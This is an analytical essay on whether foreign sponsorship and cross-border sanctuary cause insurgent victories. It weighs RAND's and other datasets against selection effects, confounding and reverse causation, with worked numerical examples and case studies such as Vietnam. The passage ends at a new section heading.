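# Does Foreign Support Make Insurgents Win? Selection Effects and Reverse Causation in the Evidence

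## The finding and the ways it could mislead

Insurgents with foreign sponsors or bases abroad have won far more often than insurgents without them. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010) studied 89 insurgencies. Among those that had ended, rebels with a safe haven won 23 of 52, and rebels without one won 3 of 22. *Teaching from experience* (Keels, Benson and Widmeier, 2020) found that in the civil wars of 1975 to 2010, rebels whose foreign trainers had once won a rebellion of their own did better than rebels with no foreign training, or with trainers who had never fought a civil war.

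The cause of this pattern matters to anyone who has to act on it. If foreign support wins wars, a government can beat an insurgency by sealing the border or pressing the sponsor to stop, and a movement that no foreign state will help has poor prospects. If sponsors mostly back groups that would have done well anyway, sealing the border gains the government much less, and the failures of unsupported rebels are a poor guide to what a strong movement could do alone. RAND announced its study in causal language, saying that insurgents "need external support to survive". In the study itself, Ben Connable and Martin Libicki are more careful, calling their findings "correlative and not necessarily causative".

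### What counts as foreign support

An insurgency is a protracted armed struggle by a non-state group against a government or an occupier, either of which is called the incumbent. The insurgents may want to take over the state, expel a foreign army, win rights or break away. Of the 89 insurgencies RAND studied, 73 had ended and 16 were still going on. RAND judged that the government had won 28 of the ended cases, the insurgents had won 26, and 19 had a mixed result in which neither side got all it wanted. Some of these verdicts are debatable. In Kenya, for example, the British crushed the Mau Mau rebellion but gave up the colony soon afterwards.

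A sponsor is a foreign state that helps insurgents. States do this largely to hurt a rival without fighting it themselves. According to Salehyan's *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (2010), the sponsor avoids some of the costs of war but loses some control over its own foreign policy. Rhodesia and South Africa, for example, helped create the rebel group Renamo to make Mozambique's government stop sheltering their opponents. Money from emigrants, such as Irish-American donations to the Provisional IRA, is not sponsorship in this sense because no state gives it.

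Datasets define foreign support differently. The *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD) Codebook* (Meier 2022), which sets the coding rules for a Swedish database of armed conflicts, lists troops, shared military facilities and joint operations, weapons, other equipment and transport, training, money, intelligence, and access to territory, plus two categories for help that fits none of these or that the sources do not specify. It counts only deliberate help with a direct military use, which excludes diplomatic backing and humanitarian aid. *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* (Rubin and Malone 2024) includes political support but excludes cases where a foreign state sends its own soldiers to fight. The same group can therefore have a sponsor in one dataset and none in another.

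Sanctuary is territory beyond the incumbent's reach where insurgents can rest, train and organize. It can be inside the country, as Fallujah was for Iraqi insurgents in the summer of 2004, when American forces stayed out of the city. Here the word means sanctuary abroad, because the dispute over foreign support is mostly about that. Such sanctuary is common. *More than Friends?* (Martínez 2013), a study of Colombia's guerrillas, cites data in which 55% of rebel groups since 1945 had operated from another country.

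Sanctuary is voluntary when the host state permits it and involuntary when the host cannot prevent it. The two are hard to distinguish because many hosts neither help the rebels nor try very hard to evict them. RAND classed sanctuary in these tolerant hosts as voluntary, for a total of 46 voluntary cases and 14 involuntary ones. Meier excludes involuntary sanctuary, reasoning that a porous border is not evidence that the host intends to help.

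### Confounding, selection and reverse causation

A confounder affects both a group's chance of receiving support and its chance of winning. A government's military dispute with a neighbour may be one. Rubin and Malone found that such disputes are among the best predictors of whether a rebel group has a sponsor. The dispute may also force the government to keep troops on the frontier that it could otherwise send against the rebels. Supported rebels would then win more often even if the support had no effect.

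A selection effect is a difference in outcomes caused by which groups receive support rather than by the support itself. When the Carter administration was considering which Afghan mujahideen to back against the Soviet-backed government in Kabul, some of its analysts argued for groups with a record of military success. Groups chosen for that reason should outperform the rest even if they never receive weapons.

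In reverse causation, insurgents receive support because they are succeeding or seem likely to succeed. France's decision to help the American revolutionaries depended on their victory at Saratoga. Sponsors can also withdraw support when a war goes badly. RAND describes China moving its support from one Angolan rebel group to another as their fortunes changed. When a sponsor deserts a losing side, the loss of support comes just before the defeat and is easily mistaken for its cause.

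Confounding and selection are closely related. If sponsors choose rebels for their relative strength (their fighting capacity compared with the incumbent's, before any foreign help), then strength is the confounder and the resulting gap in win rates is the selection effect. Reverse causation is a separate problem because it arises during the war. For example, two groups might be equally strong on the first day, but one wins a battle by luck, a foreign government notices and sends it rifles, and the group goes on to take the capital. A researcher who had measured both groups perfectly at the outset would still attribute some of the battle's effect on the outcome to the rifles.

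Rebels can also refuse support. *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham, 2011) treats support as a transaction with a supply side and a demand side, since sponsors attach conditions that a group must be willing to accept. A movement that can manage alone has reason to decline. If many strong movements declined, the unsupported groups would include some of the most capable rebels, and the bias would run the other way, making support look less useful than it is.

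### Two worked examples

Suppose there are 100 rebel groups, 50 strong and 50 weak. Without help, a strong group wins 50% of the time and a weak one 10%.

Suppose foreign support has no effect on who wins, but sponsors prefer strong groups. Of 50 strong and 50 weak groups, they back 40 strong and 10 weak ones. With or without support, strong groups win 50% of the time and weak groups 10%. Among the 50 supported groups, 20 strong ones and 1 weak one win, which is 42%. Among the 50 unsupported groups, 5 strong ones and 4 weak ones win, which is 18%. The supported groups win more than twice as often only because more of them were strong to begin with.

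If support instead adds 20 percentage points to any group's chance of winning, a strong group with a sponsor wins 70% of the time and a weak one 30%. This time the sponsors favor the groups that most need help, and back 40 weak groups and 10 strong ones. The supported groups win 19 wars out of 50, or 38%, and the unsupported groups win 21, or 42%. Support has tripled a weak group's chance of victory, yet the totals alone would make it look useless or slightly harmful.

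| | Supported: strong | Supported: weak | Supported: all | Unsupported: strong | Unsupported: weak | Unsupported: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support does nothing; sponsors prefer the strong | 20 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 21 of 50 (42%) | 5 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Support adds 20 points; sponsors prefer the weak | 7 of 10 | 12 of 40 | 19 of 50 (38%) | 20 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 21 of 50 (42%) |

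The arithmetic behind both rows is the same:

observed gap = effect of support + gap that would have existed with no support at all

The observed gap in win rates is the effect of support plus the difference in how often the two sets of groups would have won without it. In the case where support does nothing, that difference accounts for the whole gap of 24 points. In the case where support adds 20 points, the groups that sponsors chose would have won only 18% of their wars unaided, against 42% for the rest, so the observed gap is 20 − 24, or −4 points. A historian counting wins and losses sees only the observed gap, and any gap is compatible with a large effect, no effect or a harmful one, depending on how the sponsors chose.

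The lower row is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses in the total. RAND warns of the paradox when discussing how many troops a government needs, and cites admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley admitted men at a much higher rate than women overall, although women generally had the advantage within individual schools.

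### Doing without an experiment

A researcher could solve this problem by tossing a coin for each of the 100 groups and arming those that came up heads. Each half would then contain about 25 strong groups and 25 weak ones, because the toss doesn't depend on strength. If support raised the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the armed half would win about 50% of its wars and the other half about 30%, so the gap would equal the true effect. But no government will assign weapons at random, starting or feeding wars for research would be unethical, and there are few wars to study. Researchers therefore have to rely on the choices that sponsors actually made.

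The most common substitute is statistical control. The researcher compares similar groups, strong with strong and weak with weak, and attributes only the remaining difference to support. This works perfectly in the table above, where the gap within each class of group is zero in the upper row and 20 points in the lower one. Regression does the same for many traits at once.

The method can adjust only for what somebody has measured. RAND's published regression on its 73 ended cases includes the insurgents' structure, their use of terrorism, the government's popularity and strength, and several other variables, but not how many fighters the insurgents had or how well they fought. Rubin and Malone study which armed groups go on to fight civil wars, not which ones win, but they have better measures of capacity, such as whether a group has a political wing and whether it drew its first members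 from former soldiers, police or rebels. These are still rough proxies, and an intelligence service deciding whom to arm may know things about a group's commanders that no dataset contains.

Controlling for insurgents' strength will also hide a real effect of foreign support if the researcher measures strength after the sponsor's weapons have arrived, because part of that strength comes from the support. This is one reason researchers need to know both when the weapons arrived and when strength was measured.

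Dates also help with reverse causation, because support that came before a group's successes cannot have been a reward for them. Rubin and Malone cite figures from the political scientist Belgin San-Akca on 126 foreign-backed groups that fought civil wars between 1970 and 2010. Of these, 81 first received support before their conflict had reached 25 battle deaths in a year, a common threshold for counting violence as a conflict. This is fairly good evidence that sponsors often arrive early. It does not settle the question, since a sponsor may arm a group early because it expects the group to do well.

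The dates of foreign support are often missing. Rubin and Malone's dataset records whether a group ever had a sponsor but not when, so they regard their conclusions as preliminary. Martínez points out that rebels conceal their movements across borders, so researchers may have to treat a foreign base as present throughout a war when it may have existed for only part of it.

The closest thing to assigning support by coin flip is a natural experiment, in which support changes for reasons unrelated to the rebels' prospects. For example, a domestic crisis in Venezuela brought to power Hugo Chávez, who sympathized with the guerrillas in neighboring Colombia. Such a change controls for both measured and unmeasured traits, provided that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. These cases are rare, and each concerns one war and one kind of support.

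### Four accounts of the pattern

One explanation is that the correlation is largely causal, and foreign support decides insurgencies because rebels can seldom beat a state with domestic resources alone. A second is that sponsors choose rebels who can already fight, and this capacity leads to both the support and the victory. A third is that sanctuary depends on the balance of forces, either because strong rebels can secure a refuge abroad or because a weak neighbour cannot keep them out. A fourth is that support goes mainly to struggling rebels and keeps them fighting, which prolongs wars but does not necessarily win them.

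## The view that foreign support decides insurgencies

People who think foreign support decides insurgencies start from the imbalance between the two sides. A government begins the war with an army, a police force and the power to tax, while the rebels have to build all of these under attack. Most rebellions fail. A foreign state can give the rebels money and weapons from outside the government's control, and land that the government's army cannot easily enter. On this view, courage, popularity and skill still matter, but rebels seldom win with these alone.

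Jeffrey Record, a provincial adviser during the Vietnam War, argued for this view in *Beating Goliath* (2007). He examined eleven wars since 1775 and asked why the apparently weaker side had won. Political will, strategy and the incumbent's type of government all played a part, but foreign help was more consistently associated with rebel success than any of them. He found hardly any unaided victories except against very weak governments. Record does not think that help is sufficient, and in a passage that RAND quotes, he calls it "a common enabler of victorious insurgent wars, though certainly no guarantee".

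Cuba fits his exception. In the summer of 1958, Fidel Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters and little help from any state, while the Cuban army had 30,000 to 40,000 men. The army attacked and suffered some well-publicized defeats, and its soldiers began to desert. By the end of the year, the government had collapsed. It had also lost its sponsor in March, when the United States withdrew political and military support.

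The exception is reasonable, but it can easily become circular, because almost any government looks weak once it has collapsed. A proper test of Record's claim would require identifying the weak governments before knowing which ones fell. His choice of wars is also a problem. A study that begins with the victories of the weak can show that most winners had help, but not how often rebels with help lost. If nearly all rebels had sponsors, nearly all victorious rebels would have them too, so the comparison has to include the rebels who lost.

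### RAND's 89 insurgencies

Connable and Libicki's study for RAND includes failed insurgencies. They began with a list of 127 insurgencies compiled by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin. Each had killed at least 1,000 people, with an average of at least 100 a year and at least 100 dead on each side. RAND removed 51 conflicts, many of which were closer to coups or short-lived uprisings, and added 13, mostly wars that had passed 1,000 deaths after the original list ended in 1999.

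RAND then divided the 89 cases among its analysts and research assistants, most of whom already knew the war or the region. In two surveys in 2006, they answered questions about each conflict, such as whether the rebels had a foreign sponsor, whether they could retreat to a neighbouring country, and how popular they were. The answers are informed opinions, and RAND tended to enter a middle value where the facts were poorly known. The researchers also knew how the finished wars had ended, and someone who knows that the rebels won may be quicker to count a few shipments of rifles as support.

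For the 73 ended cases, RAND's tables give these results:

| | Rebel win | Mixed result | Government win | Rebels' share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary | 23 | 14 | 15 | 44% |
| No sanctuary | 3 | 5 | 13 | 14% |
| Support from a state | 21 | 12 | 11 | 48% |
| Support only from non-state groups | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| No outside support | 1 | 4 | 12 | 6% |

The study's text and tables disagree slightly. The text gives 22 ended cases without sanctuary, but the table's 21 must be right, because 52 and 21 make 73. The text also gives three wins out of 18 for groups with no outside support in one place, and only one win in another. The difference doesn't matter much, because even three wins in 18 would be 17%, still far below the 48% for groups with state support.

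Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap this large. State-supported and wholly unsupported rebels won 22 wars in total. If those wins had been distributed at random among the 61 groups, the 17 unsupported groups would have won at most one only about once in 600 tries. This calculation does not test for selection effects, however. RAND calls its findings correlative and adds that outside support does not necessarily rescue an insurgency that was not already on the way to victory.

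Supporters of the causal view have a better argument in the same study. If the gap exists because sponsors prefer strong rebels, strong rebels must win more often than weak ones. RAND's researchers rated each group's military competence, and the rating hardly predicts who won. Rebels rated high won 4 of 12 ended cases, those rated medium won 18 of 46, and those rated low won 4 of 15. A trait so weakly related to winning can't explain a gap of 30 or 40 percentage points.

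The rating is a poor measure of the rebels' strength relative to the government, which is what the selection argument concerns. RAND rated the rebels by themselves, and it notes that the highly competent rebels who lost were fighting governments of high or moderate competence. The researchers also judged each group on its record in the war, which includes whatever it did with a sponsor's weapons. RAND calls this perhaps the most subjective analysis in the study. The ratings therefore count against a selection argument based only on the rebels' own competence, but not against one based on their strength relative to the government.

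Governments that had foreign troops or aircraft fighting for them won 4 wars and lost 5, with 8 mixed results, while governments with no significant foreign help won 22 and lost 17, with 9 mixed results. If foreign powers simply backed the side likely to win, the governments they fought for should have done better. The most likely reason they didn't is that outside powers usually send troops when an ally is in trouble. Sponsors of rebels could still be more selective, since a state may feel obliged to rescue an allied government but not a guerrilla band. But the comparison makes it harder to assume that foreign backing always goes to the stronger side.

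RAND acknowledges that it left out small insurgencies that ended before reaching the threshold of 1,000 deaths, and that this may bias its results. If rebels without help are more likely to be crushed early, the unsupported groups on RAND's list are the more resilient ones, and they still won only once in 17 attempts. Counting the early failures would make the record of unsupported rebels worse. Some of that difference would again be due to selection, though, since few governments will arm a small group that is about to be defeated.

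RAND's regression scored a rebel victory as 0, a mixed result as 2 and a government victory as 3. State support shifted the score toward the rebels by 0.59, about a fifth of the scale, after adjustment for other variables, including sanctuary, the rebels' aims and the country's wealth. The regression had no measure of the rebels' strength. RAND reports that only state support and terrorism were statistically significant. The regression ranks groups whose sponsor had withdrawn below groups that never had one, so part of the 0.59 may reflect what happens when support ends.

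### Other counts of the same wars, and some new ones

The largest study to find the same pattern is *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), in which Lyall and Wilson asked why governments won about 80% of their wars against guerrillas before the First World War and well under half afterwards. They argue that modern armies, which travel in vehicles and are supplied from far away, learn too little about the local population to tell rebels from bystanders. They had to account for foreign support as a rival explanation, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its effect.

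They assembled 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each fought mainly by guerrilla methods and with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They scored foreign support from 0 to 2, with one point for military or economic aid and one for sanctuary in a neighbouring country. They coded each outcome as a government win, draw or loss, and counted a win only if the government made no political concessions. This standard is demanding, since a government that destroyed most of a rebel army and then gave the survivors seats in the cabinet would score a draw.

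Support was associated with worse results for governments in every version of the analysis that included it. Lyall and Wilson estimate that a government's expected probability of victory was 87% lower against rebels with both kinds of support than against rebels with neither in the wars of 1918 to 2005, and 68% lower in the wars after 1945. These percentages are hard to take literally because the margins of error around both extend past 100%, and a probability can't fall by more than that. The coefficients behind them are easier to interpret. Based on the coefficient for 1918 to 2005, a government's odds of winning against rebels with both kinds of support were about a fifth of its odds against rebels with neither. A government with a 60% chance of winning against rebels with neither would have about a 23% chance against rebels with both, or about 32% using the coefficient for the wars after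 1945.

These large effects remain after fairly thorough adjustments. The main models control for how democratic the government was, its military and economic power, its energy consumption per head, whether it was a foreign occupier, the altitude of the war zone and its distance from the capital. Some also control for the Cold War, the army's reliance on vehicles, the number of local languages or the country's dependence on trade. None controls for the rebels' strength before they received support. Lyall and Wilson measured the government's army a year before each war so that the fighting could not affect the measurement. But the fighting could affect their support score, which records whether the rebels received help. A group that attracted a sponsor by winning battles would get the same score as one that had a sponsor from the start.

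Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012) arrived at a similar emphasis by a different method. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*, they looked for combinations of conditions shared by wars with the same outcome. They tested 20 approaches to fighting insurgents and concluded that the rebels' tangible support "appears to be a critical center of gravity", a military term for something on which a side's ability to fight depends. Tangible support means things like recruits, weapons, money and shelter, as opposed to sympathy. Both villagers and foreign states can provide much of this, so the finding is only partly about sponsors. The method does not use statistical controls in the usual sense, and the 20 approaches are things that governments do, so they do not include how strong the rebels were to begin with.

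RAND later extended this work to 71 insurgencies in *Paths to Victory* (2013), by Paul, Clarke, Grill and Molly Dunigan. These studies are not independent confirmations of one another, because they share many of the same wars and sometimes the same judgments about them. Of the 41 wars that *Paths to Victory* added to the original 30, 37 were already on Connable and Libicki's list. Lyall and Wilson's dataset contains about three-quarters of the Fearon and Laitin wars that Connable and Libicki started from, and takes some of its information on foreign support from Record's book. Another count, by the Dupuy Institute, an American organization that studies military history, came to a contrary result.

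Nearly half of Lyall and Wilson's cases appear in none of the four standard datasets they consulted. The most useful additions are the nineteenth-century wars, and 105 of their cases date from before 1900. In their analysis of the wars up to 1917, foreign support is more strongly associated with government failure than in the later period. The pattern therefore can't be peculiar to the Cold War, when two superpowers were arming rebels all over the world. But sponsors in 1830 had the same reasons to prefer promising rebels as sponsors in 1980, so adding earlier wars doesn't remove the selection problem.

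### How aid could turn into victory

Record and RAND both use the war in South Vietnam as an example. The Vietcong, who were communist insurgents, fought a government that the United States supported with money and then with more than half a million troops. Communist North Vietnam sponsored the Vietcong and eventually sent its own army south. China and the Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam.

First, foreign support can keep a beaten force alive. An army that can find and surround guerrillas will usually destroy them, because it has more men and more guns. If the guerrillas can cross a border, a defeat delays them and causes casualties but does not end the war. The Vietnamese communists could rest and regroup in Laos and Cambodia. After American and allied Afghan forces routed the Taliban in 2001, the Taliban withdrew into Pakistan, and by 2006 they had recovered enough to take several districts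 in southern Afghanistan.

Insurgents must do more than survive to win, and a group that relies on captured weapons has to win battles before it is well armed. A sponsor removes this problem by supplying the weapons. According to figures from the historian Qiang Zhai that RAND reproduces, China sent North Vietnam about 220,000 rifles, 7,000 artillery pieces, 2 million shells and 250 million bullets in 1968, and about 140,000 rifles and 3,900 artillery pieces the next year. Record's totals for 1964 to 1975 include 1.9 million small arms, 64,530 artillery and mortar pieces, 560 tanks, nearly 16,000 vehicles and 11.4 million sets of uniforms. No movement could have captured all this from its enemy or made it in jungle workshops.

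Aid also protected North Vietnam, which was supplying the war in the south. Between 1965 and 1972 the Soviet Union delivered 90 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, 165 radars and 340 aircraft. It also sent thousands of advisers and anti-aircraft specialists. China had perhaps 150,000 to 170,000 troops in North Vietnam at the peak in 1967. Foreign soldiers repaired railways and manned anti-aircraft guns in the north, which freed Vietnamese soldiers to fight in the south.

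Heavy weapons then allowed the communists to fight a conventional war. Guerrillas can make a province ungovernable with rifles and mines, but taking a defended city generally requires artillery, vehicles and large units that can stand and fight. By 1972 the war was mostly conventional. In the Easter Offensive that year, the North Vietnamese army may have lost 100,000 men, a defeat that would have destroyed most rebel movements. China increased its deliveries to replace the lost equipment, and the Soviet Union later sent more arms, including 400 tanks.

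By then South Vietnam's supplies were running out. The United States had reduced its forces to about 35,000 in 1972 and halved its funding for South Vietnam between 1973 and 1974. By late 1974 a fifth of the South Vietnamese air force could not fly for lack of fuel and parts, commanders were rationing some artillery to three rounds per gun, and each infantryman had 85 bullets a day. North Vietnamese tanks entered Saigon the following spring. The communists needed their sponsors to still be delivering aid when the United States had largely stopped, but they did not need more aid than South Vietnam had received over the whole war.

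Record concludes that the victory could not have been "anything other than a triumph of foreign help". RAND similarly thinks that without Chinese and Soviet aid, North Vietnam could at best have kept a low-level insurgency going. This judgment is counterfactual, but the quantities involved make it plausible. It is hard to see how the communists could have lost so much in 1972 and attacked with a modern army three years later with only their own resources.

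It is harder to infer from the quantities why China and the Soviet Union gave so much. The Vietnamese communists had defeated France in 1954, and they had an organization that could move the weapons south and train people to use them. The same shipments to a divided or incompetent movement might have gone unused. Even when aid is necessary for victory, its effect can depend on abilities that the sponsor did not create.

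### North Vietnam was itself a state

A more basic objection is that North Vietnam, whose regular army took Saigon in 1975, was a state with its own government, territory and conscription, not a rebel group. The insurgents in the ordinary sense were the Vietcong. American and South Vietnamese forces devastated their organization after the Tet Offensive of 1968, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, and Record himself describes the insurgency as effectively contained by 1971.

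How much this weakens the view depends on whether North Vietnam counts as a foreign sponsor. Someone who thinks it does can call Vietnam an extreme case of foreign support, in which the sponsor took over the war from its client and won. That is good evidence that a foreign army can defeat a government, but much weaker evidence that arms and sanctuary enable guerrillas to do so, because the guerrillas had both and were losing.

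The Vietnamese communists saw North and South as one country. On that view, the North was the rebels' own base, and their foreign sponsors were China and the Soviet Union. Chinese and Soviet aid then looks decisive, but it went to a movement that already governed half the country. Few rebels are in that position, so the case would be a poor guide to what the same weapons could do for a group that controlled only a few valleys.

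Vietnam is therefore a better illustration of how aid works than a test of whether ordinary rebels need it. The statistical argument doesn't depend on Vietnam, since state-supported rebels in RAND's table would have won 20 of 43 ended cases without South Vietnam, instead of 21 of 44. But foreign militaries also did much of the decisive fighting in at least two other wars that RAND includes. The Indian army defeated Pakistan's forces in what became Bangladesh in 1971, and American air power helped the Northern Alliance, an Afghan rebel coalition, overthrow the Taliban in 2001.

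In *The Conditional Impact of Military Intervention on Internal Armed Conflict Outcomes* (2015), Patricia Sullivan and Johannes Karreth found that direct military intervention for rebels improved their chances in most conflicts. Intervention for governments helped only where the rebels could fight about as well as the state's forces or better. They argue that foreign troops supply fighting power, which rebels usually lack and governments usually have. A government that is already stronger on the battlefield has some other problem that more soldiers may not solve, such as finding the rebels or winning the loyalty of the people who hide them.

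Of these studies, Sullivan and Karreth's comes closest to controlling for rebel strength, because it accounts for the two sides' relative fighting capacity. But it fully controls for prior strength only if that capacity was measured before the sponsor's help began. This matters less for direct intervention, where the invading army's contribution is fairly clear. Most sponsors, however, send rifles, money or instructors without fighting themselves. For that kind of help, the case for a large causal effect rests on a consistent correlation, a believable mechanism, and comparisons that leave out how strong the rebels were when the help arrived.

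## The view that sponsors choose rebels who can already fight

A government that arms foreign rebels relies on people it cannot fully control, so it has good reason to choose a group that can fight, whose leaders can keep their followers in line, and whose aims are close to its own. On this view, such groups would have done better than other rebels even without foreign support.

This view explains the pattern only if sponsors prefer capable rebels and capable rebels win more often for reasons other than the sponsor's help. Salehyan and colleagues are the main source for the first claim, although they set out to explain which groups receive support, not which groups win. On the second, *It Takes Two* (2009), an earlier paper by the same three political scientists, found that strong rebels tend to fight short wars and are more likely to win outright or gain concessions. Weak rebels can survive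 for a long time in remote areas, as the FARC guerrillas did in Colombia, but the government has little reason to offer them anything.

### The problem of hiring rebels

The theory comes from economics. A principal, such as a homeowner, hires an agent, such as a builder, whose skill is hard to judge in advance and whose work is hard to supervise. Salehyan applies this to war, with the sponsor as principal and the rebel group as agent. The sponsor may pick an incompetent or unreliable group, which economists call adverse selection. The group may also use the sponsor's help for its own purposes, which Salehyan calls agency slack.

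Sudan had this second problem in South Sudan, according to *Indirect Governance at War* (Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl 2022). It armed rebels there to distract the South Sudanese government from a border dispute, but the rebels also used the weapons against other ethnic groups. Similarly, when Pakistan tried to calm tensions with India after a surge of violence in December 2001, the militants it backed in Kashmir kept fighting.

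A sponsor can supervise its rebels by training them, sending advisers, or sheltering them on territory it can expel them from. But close supervision is visible, and it can ruin a group's reputation at home. Rwanda sent troops to support the RCD, a rebel group in Congo, and the Rwandan army oversaw the group's operations. The RCD had substantial military success, but most of the local population came to see it as an instrument of Rwandan occupation. A sponsor that chooses its rebels well has less need to supervise them.

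Sponsors cannot observe a rebel group's competence directly, so they look for signs of it. Rubin and Malone argue that veterans bring knowledge of military operations, and that a political wing and a clear chain of command suggest the leaders can prevent splits and unauthorized violence. A common ethnicity, religion or ideology suggests that the group shares the sponsor's goals.

Veterans and a clear chain of command help rebels win with or without a sponsor, so sponsors who prefer rebels with these advantages can create a selection effect. Sharing a religion with a foreign government may make rebels more trustworthy to that government without making them better at fighting. The selection argument therefore depends on how much sponsors care about competence as opposed to loyalty.

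Rebels who can manage alone may refuse help because of the conditions attached. A sponsor may require them to drop some of their goals or to disclose information that it can later use against them. Accepting help can also reduce their local support. Rwanda, for example, used its aid to the M23 rebels in Congo to influence their use of violence, which damaged the group's reputation there.

The strongest groups are the least attractive to a cautious sponsor because they are the hardest to restrain once they have its weapons. The weakest may be unable to sustain a campaign even with help. Support should therefore be most common among groups of middling strength, which are useful to a sponsor but still need one.

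### A peak in the middle

Salehyan and colleagues tested this theory on rebel groups in armed conflicts since 1945. Their dataset records each group's estimated strength, organization, territory and foreign support. In the version that Salehyan describes, 134 of 285 groups had an explicit or widely accepted link with a foreign government, and another 30 had an alleged one. Most sponsors gave arms or money. Foreign troops fought alongside the rebels in only 20 cases.

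Salehyan and colleagues measure the rebels' strength relative to the government they are fighting, which suits the selection argument better than RAND's rating of the rebels alone. They found that moderately strong groups were more likely to have foreign support than weak or strong ones. Support was also more likely where rebels had a constituency in another country, where the government had an international rival, and where the government received foreign help.

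Sponsors who prefer moderately strong rebels can create a selection effect, because most rebels start out much weaker than the state, so a moderately strong group is stronger than most. If sponsors simply backed the rebels most likely to win, support would instead be most common among the strongest groups.

Suppose 100 rebel groups include 60 weak, 30 moderately strong and 10 strong ones, which win 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, with or without foreign support. If sponsors back 20 of the weak groups, 20 of the moderate ones and 5 of the strong ones, the supported groups win 11 wars out of 45, or 24%, and the unsupported groups win 10 out of 55, or 18%. If all ten strong groups refuse help, the supported groups win 8 out of 40, or 20%, and the unsupported groups win 13 out of 60, or 22%. In this example, sponsors' preference for moderately strong groups gives supported groups a fairly small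 advantage, which disappears when the strongest groups refuse help.

The timing problem may also affect this finding. The dataset takes its wars from a list that includes a conflict only once it has caused 25 battle deaths in a year. Nearly two-thirds of the groups in San-Akca's data had sponsors before reaching that threshold. If the groups in the two datasets are similar, most supported rebels already had a sponsor when they entered the dataset, and their recorded strength may come partly from the sponsor's help.

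Rhodesia and South Africa helped create Renamo, and Salehyan writes that by all accounts it was viable only because of outside support. Any strength a researcher measured in Renamo during the war in Mozambique was therefore not the reason its sponsors chose it.

This problem affects the two ends of the scale differently. Weapons and training move supported groups up the scale, leaving fewer of them in the weak category, so weak groups could have a low rate of support even if sponsors paid no attention to strength. The same process would add supported groups to the strong category, so it cannot easily explain why strong groups have less support than moderate ones. The evidence that the strongest rebels do without sponsors is therefore more convincing than the evidence that sponsors avoid the weakest. This counts against the selection argument, which depends on sponsors avoiding weak rebels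 and is weaker if strong rebels go without support.

### How much the rebels' traits explain

Rubin and Malone tested the selection argument more directly, though on a different outcome. They asked whether sponsorship is pivotal in turning a small armed group into a party to a civil war, or whether the traits that attract sponsors also make civil war likely. They analyzed 1,198 armed groups in 1,274 conflicts between 1970 and 2012, including many groups too small to appear in other datasets, and used the same threshold of 25 battle deaths for a civil war.

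| | Reached civil war | Did not | Share reaching civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a sponsor | 169 | 159 | 52% |
| No sponsor | 91 | 855 | 10% |

Rubin and Malone wanted to find out how much of this large gap the groups' traits explain. They built a statistical model that predicted civil war from the factors that predict sponsorship, such as combat experience, a political wing, foreign ties and conditions in neighbouring countries. They fitted it to 1,082 of the conflicts, tested its predictions on the rest, and then added sponsorship to see whether the predictions improved.

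They measured each model's accuracy as the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen group that fought a civil war than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model using only sponsorship scored 0.72. The model without sponsorship scored 0.897, and adding sponsorship raised this only to 0.921. Rubin and Malone conclude that sponsorship adds little to what the groups' other traits explain.

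The first part of the result is good evidence for selection. A model without data on sponsorship can predict quite well which groups will fight civil wars, using traits that sponsors look for. Adding sponsorship improves the prediction only a little, but this does not imply that its effect is small, because the first model left little room for improvement. Sponsorship closed nearly a quarter of the remaining distance to a perfect score.

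Another of Rubin and Malone's results points to a larger role for sponsorship than they allow. They measure how well each model fits the data by its deviance, which is lower when the fit is better. Adding sponsorship to the model reduced the deviance from 782 to 692. Under the usual test for this kind of model, a reduction of about 4 from adding one variable is statistically significant. The reduction of 90 is therefore very strong evidence that sponsored groups were more likely to fight civil wars than unsponsored groups with similar measured traits, although they describe the improvement as not significant.

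The reason is harder to establish. The data do not show when support began, so some sponsors may have arrived only after a war had grown large enough to interest them, which would be reverse causation. Sponsors may also have helped groups set up political wings or recruit veterans, in which case adjusting for those traits would hide part of the sponsors' effect. A group can also reach 25 battle deaths without coming close to winning. The study makes it likely that selection explains a good part of the link between sponsorship and civil war, but it does not show that selection explains all of it, and the link with victory could be different.

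### Rivals and relatives

Defenders of the causal view can reply that sponsors often care more about whom the rebels are fighting, or who the rebels are, than about how well they fight. South Africa supported Renamo while Mozambique supported the African National Congress, which was fighting South Africa's white-minority government. Iran supports Hamas and Hezbollah against Israel. A government with an enemy next door may have only one or two rebel groups to choose from, and it may back one of them because it has no better option. Some sponsors deliberately back weak rebels, and this support may prolong a war without winning it.

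The studies that support the selection argument also support this reply. Salehyan and colleagues found that strength mattered, but so did rivalries and foreign constituencies. Rubin and Malone's two best predictors of sponsorship were disputes with neighbours and the poverty of the surrounding region, followed by a political wing, a shared religion and combat experience.

Shared ethnicity can reduce a sponsor's need to control its rebels. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl studied support between 1975 and 2009 and found that sponsors with ethnic ties to the rebels were more likely to support them at a distance, giving weapons or money without training or shelter. India, which has its own Tamil population, at first supported the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka in this way. The study concerns how sponsors managed groups they had already chosen, so it does not show that ethnicity determined the choice, but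 it suggests that trust can replace some of the precautions that the theory of hiring rebels predicts.

Sponsors also avoided committing to one group when several were fighting the same government. Syria, for example, moved its support among competing Palestinian groups in the 1970s and 1980s and disciplined them by threatening to replace them. Such competition gives a sponsor a reason to compare groups and a way to do it. Selection on competence is therefore more plausible in a war with ten rebel groups than in a war with one.

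Rivalry and ethnicity probably affect the rebels' chances even without sponsorship, so support given for those reasons is not as good as randomly assigned support for measuring the effect of sponsorship. People of the same ethnic group across a border can supply recruits and hiding places even if their government does nothing. Rubin and Malone found that groups formed among refugees and other displaced people were more likely to have sponsors, and they think such communities can also make mass recruitment easier. Rivalry can help rebels by tying down the government's army elsewhere. The reply therefore weakens the claim that sponsors choose rebels for their fighting ability, but supported and unsupported groups still differ in other ways.

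### The government's friends

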